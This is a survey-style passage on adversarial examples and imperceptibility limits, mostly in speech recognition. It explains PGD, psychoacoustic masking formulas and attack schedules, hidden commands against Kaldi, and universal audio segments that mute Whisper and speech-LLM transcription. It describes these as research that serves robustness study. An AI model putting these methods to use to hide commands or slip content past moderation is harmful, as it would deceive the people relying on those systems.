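# Imperceptibility constraints in adversarial attacks on speech, video and tabular models

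## Adversarial examples and why they are required to be imperceptible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, a researcher adds faint noise to a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, and the classifier returns a different label although people still see the same picture. Similar attacks exist against models that transcribe speech, recognise actions in video, or process tabular data such as loan applications. Most of this research imposes an imperceptibility constraint, which limits the alteration to what researchers assume people will not notice.

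Adversarial attacks predate the requirement that they be imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, edited spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter a neural network's output, found that barely visible noise could do it, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

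### What the attacker wants and knows

An adversarial attack adds a perturbation δ to the original input x, so the model receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how changing any number in the input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return a confidence score with each label, and an attacker can use these scores to estimate which changes push the model towards an error. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) treats access to such scores as realistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing defences against white-box attackers, because a defence that withstands them also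 withstands attackers who know less, but not necessarily the other way round.

A black-box attacker can also avoid most of the queries. Adversarial examples often transfer: an input built against one model also causes errors in another, so the attacker can prepare it on a model of their own. Some perturbations also work on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such a pattern by going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the pattern back to the permitted size. With pixel values running from 0 to 255 and no value changed by more than 10, the patterns altered the labels of 78 to 94 percent of images not used to compute them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. On a network other than the one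 it was computed for, a pattern altered between 39 and 74 percent. Those networks are now a decade old, and the transfer figures assume an attacker who knows the target's training data and its list of labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most studies of transfer make this assumption, which leaves the threat from an attacker who knows neither unclear.

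### The standard problem and projected gradient descent

Most work on images poses the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here y is the correct answer, θ are the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget ε that makes the loss largest. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss measured against the chosen wrong answer.

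The $\ell_p$ norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$. Researchers mostly use three versions: $\ell_0$ counts the changed entries, $\ell_2$ is the straight-line length, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. Changing every number by 0.1 gives a size of 3,072 in $\ell_0$, about 5.5 in $\ell_2$ and only 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. The choice of norm therefore determines whether the attacker may make a few large changes or many small ones.

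The usual way to attack the problem is projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For each number in the input, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every number by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted point, which under an $\ell_\infty$ budget means reducing any change larger than ε to ε. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

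These steps may not end at the worst possible perturbation, so attackers restart from random points inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used the procedure for defence, training the parameters θ to minimise the loss that the attacker maximises, which is called adversarial training. The resulting model for small colour photographs kept 46 percent accuracy under attack. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) still listed projected gradient descent as a well-known baseline for every $\ell_p$ norm.

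### Three jobs for one inequality

The condition $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ is meant to keep the correct answer unchanged, keep the attacker unnoticed, and set a budget by which researchers can compare attacks. These purposes rest on different assumptions, and the condition can achieve one without achieving another.

An attack succeeds only if the model's output is wrong for the altered input, so researchers need to know the correct output for that input. Asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive, but if the change is small enough, researchers can reuse the original image's label. The early argument for the $\ell_\infty$ norm relied on this reasoning. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy assumed that a change below the precision of a stored pixel, 1/255 of the range, is certain to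 preserve the true class. Later budgets are many times larger, and there the assumption can fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, within a commonly reported $\ell_0$ budget. They then examined a classifier that was mathematically proven to keep its correct output on 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On digits that the team edited by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12 percent of the time, because its output stayed the same when the correct answer changed. A shift of 0.4 on a scale from black to white is plainly visible, so the result is stronger evidence against large budgets than against faint noise, although Tramèr and colleagues report some of the same harm in models trained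 to resist changes below 0.1.

Attackers often need to stay unnoticed because a person who recognises an attack can often stop it. But an attacker may need to preserve an input's content and have no reason to hide the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past copy-detection software. The fight must remain watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping or a wide border. Real pirates do use such obvious alterations.

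The budget lets researchers compare attacks: if two cause errors equally often, they still rank the one that needs the smaller perturbation as stronger. *AdvAD* (2025) reports an average $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.014 and $\ell_2$ size of 1.34 at a success rate of almost 99.9 percent, about half the perturbation of a leading earlier method. But a change can escape notice and still far exceed any usual budget. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) compared two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, with versions that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted until a classifier mislabelled them. Each altered photograph looks like the original to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values differ, and the largest single change is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

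### Few real attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues criticized the requirement that changes be imperceptible. They classified attackers by the inputs they may submit. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. Others must preserve the content, produce something that looks unsuspicious, or deliver a payload such as working malware, and some face no restriction at all. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face the strictest restriction, and found no compelling case.

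An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Many papers nevertheless motivated small perturbations with an attacker who subtly alters the sign. Stealth matters more in attacks on voice assistants, since an attacker might hide a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. Even there, the listener has never heard an unaltered version to compare it with, so the sound only has to seem innocent. A short burst of unintelligible noise might arouse no more suspicion than a nearly perfect copy of a clean recording. If the device answers aloud, its reply may also expose the attack, even if the command was well hidden.

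Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge limits to the claim, since a subtler attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone finds it. Subtlety can also help against automated defences. Printed patches, which cover part of a scene with a loud pattern, can cause errors while being obvious to everyone, but according to *IAP* (2025), recent defences use that conspicuousness to locate and neutralise them. Hiding is therefore often useful to an attacker but seldom essential, which is one reason some researchers prefer to limit attackers by what a change costs them.

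### Norms are a poor measure of what people perceive

Even if an attacker does have to hide, it is doubtful that an $\ell_p$ limit describes what people can detect. Sharif and colleagues asked whether closeness in the norm is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. The rotated photographs show that it is not necessary, since they look like the originals but are far from them in the norm. To test whether it is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran a study with 399 people recruited online to see whether images that are close in the norm always look alike.

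Separate groups of people labelled original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images that the researchers had altered by a comparable amount to mislead both people and the model. For handwritten digits with roughly 4.5 percent of the pixels changed, people were right 95 percent of the time on the originals, 97 percent on the ordinary adversarial examples and 3 percent on those meant to mislead people too. For small photographs, the corresponding figures were 93, 89 and 57 percent at an $\ell_2$ distance of 6, and 91, 79 and 36 percent at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1. At that $\ell_\infty$ distance, even the ordinary attack made the pictures harder to recognise.

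The experiment shows that the limits permit conspicuous changes, but not that published attacks make them. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge this and add that lower limits might rule out the misleading images. Their participants named what each image showed and were not asked whether someone had tampered with it, so the study bears most directly on whether people still label an altered image correctly. A picture of a dog covered in coloured speckle would pass such a test, even though anyone who saw it would suspect tampering.

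Unrestricted attacks drop the norm limit and aim for images that look natural in other ways. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a study with more than 30,000 ratings from online participants, people easily told such images from authentic ones, although several of the attacks' inventors had described the results as imperceptible. Some researchers now set norm limits by asking people directly, though on a small scale. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts voted on what counted as unnoticeable and settled on 16/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2 for $\ell_2$.

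Tramèr and colleagues give a reason not to expect a perfect measure, which is that building one would be as hard as solving the original recognition task. Under such a measure, any two images of the same class would be closer together than two images of different classes, so anyone who had it could always classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

### Why researchers keep the simple bound

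Carlini and colleagues concede most of this, calling the $\ell_p$ setting "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They defend it because it makes robustness claims precise and testable. A single successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim that a model withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to 1.5, but there is no such test for the claim that it withstands every change people would overlook. They also argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, so the bounded problem is a sensible place to begin. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise describes robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes as necessary but not sufficient.

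The record up to 2018 supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported, and fixed budgets made such failures demonstrable. However, progress within the budget did not carry over to attackers outside it. The same team tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When they freely repainted the background but left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. A good score under the bound is evidence of robustness within it, but a security claim also needs an argument that real attackers are confined to it.

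### Speech, video and tables

The standard problem also assumes that the attacker can set each number in the input directly, which Carlini and colleagues note is often left implicit. This assumption is reasonable for an image file, but for the speech, video and tabular inputs discussed below, whether it is reasonable depends on how the data reach the model.

| Input | What one number stands for | Who might notice a change | What the attacker can physically alter |
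|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Air pressure at one instant | Anyone in earshot, or a person who plays the recording | The audio file, or the sound in a room |
| Video | Brightness of one colour at one pixel in one frame | Viewers, or people at the filmed scene | The file or stream, or the lighting, clothing and objects in front of the camera |
| Table row | A quantity or a coded category, such as income or occupation | A clerk or auditor, an automatic check, or nobody | The facts behind the record or the answers on a form, usually in some columns only |

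A speech recogniser takes in a waveform, commonly 16,000 numbers per second of sound. Many systems first convert the waveform into the energy at each pitch over short stretches of time. The output is text, so a targeted attacker can choose a whole sentence for the recogniser to produce. A loud tone can keep people from hearing a quieter one close to it, but a norm computed on the waveform does not account for this.

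A video classifier takes a clip as a stack of frames and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, for example "running" or "opening a door". The clip is made of pixel values, like a photograph, but has far more of them. The frames also play in sequence, so a change too faint to see in any single frame may show up as flicker.

A tabular classifier takes one row, often with only a few dozen columns, and returns a class or a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The columns have different units, and some hold categories with no natural distance between them. A row must also obey rules that do not apply to photographs, such as that a total must equal the sum of its parts. Adding 0.1 to every entry could produce a record that looks normal to a person but fails a simple validity check.

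## Hiding a perturbation in speech: loudness and auditory masking

Speech researchers first took their measure of a small change from work on images. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, kept the common image rule, which limits the largest single change, but stated the limit in decibels relative to the recording:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\left(\max_i |\delta_i|\right) - 20\log_{10}\left(\max_i |x_i|\right)$$

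Here $x_i$ is one sample of the recording, an integer between about −32,768 and 32,768, and $\delta_i$ is the change to it. If the perturbation peaks at 100 and the recording at 10,000, the two terms are 40 and 80, so the distortion is −40 dB. Each 20 dB decrease means the perturbation's peak is ten times smaller relative to the recording's, so the same noise counts as a smaller distortion in a loud recording than in a quiet one.

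### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser built on a recurrent neural network, and assumed full knowledge of its parameters. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank symbol. A decoder then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences of symbols can produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of those sequences' probabilities. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. An attacker who minimises this loss can target a whole sentence without first choosing a letter for each frame.

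The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where t is the target phrase, ℓ is the CTC loss, c sets how much the loss counts, and τ is the loudness limit. Whenever the search found a perturbation that produced the phrase, Carlini and Wagner lowered τ and continued, until they could find no quieter solution.

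Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings from a public speech collection and chose ten incorrect target phrases at random for each. Every attack produced its target phrase exactly. The perturbation's peak level relative to the recording's averaged −31 dB, which they compared to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. For 95 percent of the attacks, the level was between −15 and −45 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is almost a fifth of the recording's.

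The distortion required also depended on the goal. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as a sentence took −20 dB on average. A refined loss, which stops pushing letters that are already correct, lowered the average for ordinary speech to −38 dB. However, those quieter attacks were reliable only when the decoder took the most probable symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate sentences often returned something close to the target but not identical. A little random noise was also enough to undo the perturbations. Making them survive such noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making them survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB.

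Carlini and Wagner conceded that their measure might be imperfect but argued that people would not notice a small enough perturbation. They invited readers to listen to the clips but did not run a listening test. Qin, Carlini and colleagues ran one for *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). Listeners reported background noise in 66 percent of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method, compared with 19 percent of unaltered clips.

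The loudness limit helps explain this because it is the same at every moment of the recording. According to Qin and colleagues, the attack therefore adds a small amount of noise throughout. The speech may cover this noise during a loud vowel, but nothing covers it in a pause between words or at pitches where the speaker's voice has little energy. The loudness measure is computed from only two peaks, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

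### How a louder sound hides a quieter one

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, which is called frequency masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear. An attacker can also exploit it by adding noise only where the recording masks it. The attacker needs to know the masking threshold, which is the level below which the recording hides other sound at a given frequency and moment. Qin and colleagues computed it in four steps.

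They first computed the short-time spectrum, which shows how much energy the recording has at each frequency over a short stretch of time, called a window. Each window was 2,048 samples long, about an eighth of a second, and a new one started every 512 samples. A Fourier transform turned each window into 1,025 levels in decibels, one per frequency. Because playback volume can't be determined from the file, they shifted the levels so that the strongest frequency in each window was at 96 dB.

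Qin and colleagues next looked for the maskers, the frequencies strong enough to hide others. A masker has to be a local peak in the spectrum, louder than the faintest sound a person can hear at that frequency in silence, and the strongest frequency within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the range of human hearing into 24 bands, based on how people perceive pitch. Noise-like sounds mask more than pure tones, but they treated every masker as a tone, which makes the masking threshold stricter.

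The third step is spreading, which determines how far each masker's effect reaches. For a masker of level L at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold it creates at position b′ is

$$T(b') = L - 6.025 - 0.275\,b - s\,|b' - b|$$

The slope s is 27 dB per Bark for sounds lower in pitch than the masker. For higher sounds it is 27 − 0.37(L − 40) if the masker's level L is above 40 dB, and 27 otherwise, so loud sounds mask higher pitches much better than lower ones. For example, a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 hertz, which is about 8.5 on the Bark scale, hides sounds of up to about 72 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB one Bark higher and 45 dB one Bark lower.

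Finally, they combined the individual maskers' thresholds into one global threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency k. They converted these thresholds and the threshold in silence to power, added them, and converted the sum back to decibels. For example, two contributions of 50 dB give a threshold of 53 dB.

The masking threshold models an average listener, and researchers can make it stricter or looser. Qin and colleagues considered only masking within a window, but a loud sound also hides quieter ones shortly before and after it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which describes attacks on networks that remove noise from recordings, accounts for this effect and lowers the threshold by 12 to 16 dB to make the perturbation harder to hear.

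### Optimising under the threshold

Qin and colleagues turned the threshold into a loss that grows only when the perturbation exceeds it:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\left\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right\}$$

Here $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, on the same decibel scale as the recording, and K is the number of frequencies. A loss like this, which is zero up to a limit and then rises linearly, is called a hinge loss.

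Suppose there are only three frequency bands, with thresholds of 40, 60 and 50 dB, and the perturbation has levels of 35, 66 and 53 dB. It is 5 dB below the first threshold, which counts as an excess of 0, and it exceeds the other two by 6 and 3 dB. The loss is the mean excess, 3, so the unused 5 dB in the first band do not offset the excess elsewhere. A perturbation of 59 dB would add nothing to the loss in the second band but would exceed the threshold in the first by 19 dB, a difference that a single limit on loudness cannot capture.

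The attack minimises the recogniser's loss on the target sentence plus α times the masking loss. Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise both from the start when nothing else limited the size of the perturbation, because they had to fool the recogniser while also bringing a very large perturbation under the masking threshold at every frequency. A perturbation that is already small exceeds the threshold by less, so they split the search into two stages.

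The first stage ignores masking. It starts by limiting the change to any sample to 2,000, looks for a perturbation that produces the target sentence, and tightens the limit each time it succeeds. This is close to the 2018 method. The second stage starts from this perturbation, removes the limit and adds the masking loss with a small weight α. Every 20 steps, α increases by a fifth if the recogniser still outputs the target, and every 50 steps, it decreases by a fifth if the recogniser does not. Increasing α penalises the audible parts of the perturbation more heavily. The perturbation can now become louder than the first stage allowed, provided that the speech masks the extra energy. But because the loss only penalises exceeding the masking threshold and doesn't forbid it, the final perturbation may still be above the threshold in places.

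They attacked Lingvo, a neural recogniser that was state of the art in 2019. They drew 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and altered each so that Lingvo would transcribe it as a different sentence of similar length from the collection. Lingvo produced the intended sentence exactly for all 1,000 altered clips, but it got every word right on only 58.6 percent of the originals. These results apply to audio files fed directly to the recogniser. In simulated rooms with echo, none of the masked clips worked without further changes.

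### What listeners noticed

To find out whether masking hid the noise, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. The participants wore headphones and could replay clips as often as they liked. Each took one of three tests. The tests used 100 of the attacked clips, clips attacked with the 2018 method for the same target sentences, and the originals.

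| Question | Clean baseline | Masked attack | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | 50%, by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered yes) | 85%, for truly identical clips | 76% | 24% |

Qin and colleagues consider the first test the most realistic, since the victim of an attack would have no original clip for comparison. The difference between 23 and 19 percent was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the masked clips do not stand out as noisy, although a study of this size could miss a small difference. Listeners also reported only whether they heard noise, not whether they suspected an attack. Many clean recordings contain noise, and listeners reported some in almost a fifth of the unaltered audiobook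 clips.

The second test shows that the perturbation is not strictly inaudible. If participants guessed whenever they heard no difference, a score of 66 percent means that they detected the alteration in about a third of the comparisons. The attack therefore does not meet Qin and colleagues' own definition of imperceptibility, which requires that people cannot tell the two clips apart. It is still a clear improvement on the 2018 attack. In direct comparisons between the two attacks, participants preferred the masked clip 83 percent of the time.

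In the third test, participants only had to say whether they heard any difference between two clips, not which was the original. They wrongly reported a difference in 15 percent of identical pairs, and the masked attack raised this to 24 percent, so masking left a small audible trace in some clips. Listeners also improved with practice, by about 3 percent from the first half of the tests to the second. Participants never had to write down what they heard, so the study provides only indirect evidence that the attacks left the words intelligible.

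### Commands hidden in a hybrid recogniser

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, asked people to write down the words they heard. They developed their attack around the same time as the first version of Carlini and Wagner's, using the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with older methods. The network estimates which speech sound is present at each moment, and a separate search through a graph of possible pronunciations and word sequences finds the most likely sentence.

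Schönherr and colleagues built the threshold into each step of the search. At each frequency and moment, they calculated the gap between the current perturbation and the threshold, and scaled the next change to that gap, making no further change where no gap remained. A tolerance λ, in decibels, allowed the perturbation to exceed the threshold. They also chose the timing and pace of the hidden command to fit the recording, because a good match requires less noise.

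They measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Inserted words can push it above 100 percent. Here the "correct" text is the hidden command, so a low rate means a successful attack. The following results are for speech recordings after 500 steps of the search.

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate for the hidden command | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
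|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The strictest setting left most commands unrecognisable within 500 steps, and some noise still exceeded the threshold because a change at one frequency affects neighbouring frequencies. More steps or a looser setting made some commands recognisable. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps and stopped at the first exact match, 98 of 100 attempts on speech succeeded with a tolerance of 40 dB. Music hid the noise better than speech at every setting.

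In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed a mixture of original and attacked recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59 percent on the originals and 12.61 percent on the attacked versions, so the attack left the correct transcript of these recordings unchanged. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, which probably explains most of the errors but does not affect the comparison. Nobody recognised a hidden command, and nobody could make out any speech even when the perturbation was played on its own.

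It was less successful at hiding that something had been added. Another 30 people rated the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100, and the researchers excluded three of them for unreliable ratings. The versions made with hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without, but listeners usually rated the originals higher still. The attacked versions often scored about as well as the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birds. As in Qin and colleagues' second test, the listeners could compare each version with the original, which a victim could not do.

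The same experiments show the weakness of a simpler measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total energy of the recording with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

A higher ratio means less noise. Successful attacks had an average ratio of 21.8 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB, and 19.4 dB with a tolerance of 0. The stricter setting therefore had more noise overall, even though less of it exceeded the hearing threshold. The ratio measures how much energy the perturbation has, but not whether the speech masks it.

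The hearing threshold also has a drawback as a budget for comparing attacks. Schönherr et al. and Qin et al. used different formulas, recognisers and listening tests, and Qin et al. wrote that they could not directly compare the two sets of results. An attack that stays below one group's threshold might exceed the other's.

According to *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, user studies suggest that norm limits keep a perturbation unnoticed when the attacker wants to mislead a speaker-verification system or change a single word, but these limits may be too strict to allow changing a whole sentence. Researchers have since applied hearing thresholds to models that output audio instead of text. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) describes attacks on systems that clean up noisy speech, with tolerances from 0 to 40 dB and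 an additional $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation.

### Quiet perturbations against Whisper

DeepSpeech, Lingvo and Kaldi are typical of the speech recognisers of 2018 and 2019. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a family of open-source models trained on about 680,000 hours of speech. These models cope well with ordinary background noise, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether they also withstand noise designed to fool them.

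Without any attack, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 1.6 percent. An untargeted perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which means a ten-thousandth of the recording's energy, raised it to 34.1 percent. Random noise needed as much energy as the speech to produce a similar error rate, 32.6 percent. Whisper's smaller models made even more errors under attack. Olivier and Raj also attacked a recogniser with a comparable architecture but far less training data. It handled random noise much worse than a Whisper model of similar size but was about equally vulnerable to adversarial noise, so Whisper's large training set gave no extra protection against untargeted attacks.

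Targeted attacks were harder. The standard method often failed on the first word fragment of the target sentence, so Olivier and Raj doubled that fragment's weight in the loss. After that, between 53 and 100 percent of attacks produced the exact sentence, depending on the model. The perturbation averaged 41.3 dB below the speech for the smallest English-only model and 26.6 dB below for the largest multilingual model, which is about thirty times as much energy. These figures come from only 17 recordings. Olivier and Raj also set 30 dB as the minimum for a successful attack but report lower averages for the two largest models, so the success rates for those models are less certain.

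The multilingual models have a further weakness, because they identify the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj made the model choose the wrong language with a perturbation 45 dB below the speech, which raised the word error rate above 100 percent for Armenian and Lithuanian. A universal perturbation 40 dB below the speech raised the rate by 20 to 40 percentage points across the languages they tested.

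Olivier and Raj called their perturbations nearly imperceptible based on their signal-to-noise ratio. This is plausible at 40 dB, but a ratio cannot replace a listening test. They also did not use a masking threshold, so their results do not show how much of the noise needed to attack the larger models could be hidden under the speech.

### Short audible segments

An attacker can also leave the speech untouched and put a short sound in front of it. Whisper produces text piece by piece and stops when it outputs a special end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a sound that makes this marker the most likely first output, so that the transcript is empty. For each model, they optimised a single 0.64-second segment over many recordings so that it would also work on new speech.

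The adversarial segments made eight Whisper models return an empty transcript for between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of unseen recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even those transcripts were missing many words. The segments also worked on more than 90 percent of recordings from three other collections, including TED talks and television broadcasts.

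Speech cannot mask a segment that plays before the speech starts. Raina and colleagues instead limited the segment's length, so that a listener would have little time to notice anything odd, and kept it quieter than typical speech. They concluded from its spectrum that it probably sounds like static. Olivier and Raj had tried to hide the perturbation within the speech. Raina and colleagues only needed theirs to pass for an ordinary recording fault, which is a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued that such noise need not arouse suspicion.

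The correct transcript stays the same because the speech itself is unchanged. Whether the added sound exposes the attacker depends on the situation. Raina and colleagues describe someone trying to get a recording of hate speech past automatic moderation. The attack still works if the audience hears the static, unless someone reports the recording and a human moderator listens to it. Raina and colleagues also suggest that people could use such segments to protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

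A universal segment needs no new computation for each recording, but is specific to its model. Raina and colleagues could train one segment to work on several Whisper models, but do not expect it to mute a model it was not trained on. Changing the task can also weaken the segment. When the medium-sized model translated speech into English instead of transcribing it, its segment muted only 11 percent of French recordings and 51 percent of German ones. Shorter or quieter segments were also less effective, particularly against the larger and the multilingual models. Against smaller models, it seems possible to make the segment somewhat less audible, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports settings that do so while keeping most of its effect.

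Newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model, so that users can ask questions about a recording as well as have it transcribed. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, tried the muting attack on two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. An adversarial segment of 0.64 seconds never muted Qwen2-Audio but did increase its errors. A 1.6-second segment muted about 96 percent of recordings, and a 3.2-second segment muted practically all. On Granite-Speech, the attack's success depended more on how the system selected its output. A 3.2-second segment muted 98.5 percent of recordings when the system took the most likely next word fragment each time, but only 46 percent when it compared five candidate sentences.

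Ma and colleagues say these models need longer segments because they are larger, with about nine times as many parameters as the medium-sized Whisper. The models also differ in design, so size may not be the whole explanation. Either way, three seconds of strange sound before someone speaks are harder to dismiss than half a second. Ma and colleagues also trained segments that mute only speakers of a particular gender or language and are meant to leave other recordings unaffected. Someone who tested the system with a speaker outside the targeted group could hear the segment and still see a normal transcript.

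### Live speech and resynthesised speech

Most of these attacks start from a finished recording. An attacker who wants to disrupt the transcription of live speech has to prepare the noise before the words are spoken. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that transcribes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict how the sentence continues, and generates a perturbation for the next three seconds. They simulated this on recordings and fed the result directly to Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser from 2020. The word error rate rose from 2 to 35.6 percent, about three times the error rate under the best earlier attack of this kind.

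Xie and colleagues rejected $\ell_p$ limits because they correspond poorly to what people hear, and instead required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB. The perturbation can then have up to a hundredth of the speech's energy, a hundred times as much as under a 40 dB limit. Even with hearing thresholds, Schönherr and colleagues' attacks had ratios of around 20 dB, and listeners could usually tell them from the originals. Noise this strong is therefore probably audible without masking, although that may not matter to someone who wants to jam a transcription service. Xie and colleagues' attack also did more damage than projected gradient descent with access to the whole recording. An attacker with the full recording could in principle have used the same perturbation, so the result suggests that the baseline could have been stronger.

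*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that generates a new recording instead of adding noise to the original. It alters the features a neural network extracts from speech, then passes them to a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features. The new waveform need not match the old one sample by sample, so neither a norm nor a signal-to-noise ratio measures how similar the two sound. The attack instead limits how much the features change. Larger changes cause more transcription errors but make the recording sound noticeably worse.

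Recordings built against the small Whisper model also caused errors in the smallest and largest Whisper models, including versions that were adversarially trained or preprocessed their input. They caused errors in recognisers outside the Whisper family as well. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* supports its claim that the attack does not noticeably degrade quality with perceptual metrics, which are formulas that estimate how good speech sounds. The SCOOTER study showed for images that a claim of imperceptibility can fail once people judge the results, so a good score on these metrics is weaker evidence than a test with listeners.

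## Speech attacks played through a loudspeaker

Voice assistants record their input with a microphone, so an attacker usually has to play the altered recording aloud. Researchers call this an over-the-air attack. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound before it reaches the recogniser. People can still understand the speech, but these changes can destroy a perturbation that depends on the exact values in an audio file.

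### What a room does to sound

Sound takes many paths from a loudspeaker to a microphone. The direct sound arrives first, followed by copies that have bounced off walls, furniture and people. The copies are usually weaker and have a different balance of frequencies. The room impulse response describes the combined effect of all these paths. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted a single, extremely short click.

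If x is the recording and h is the impulse response, the microphone receives

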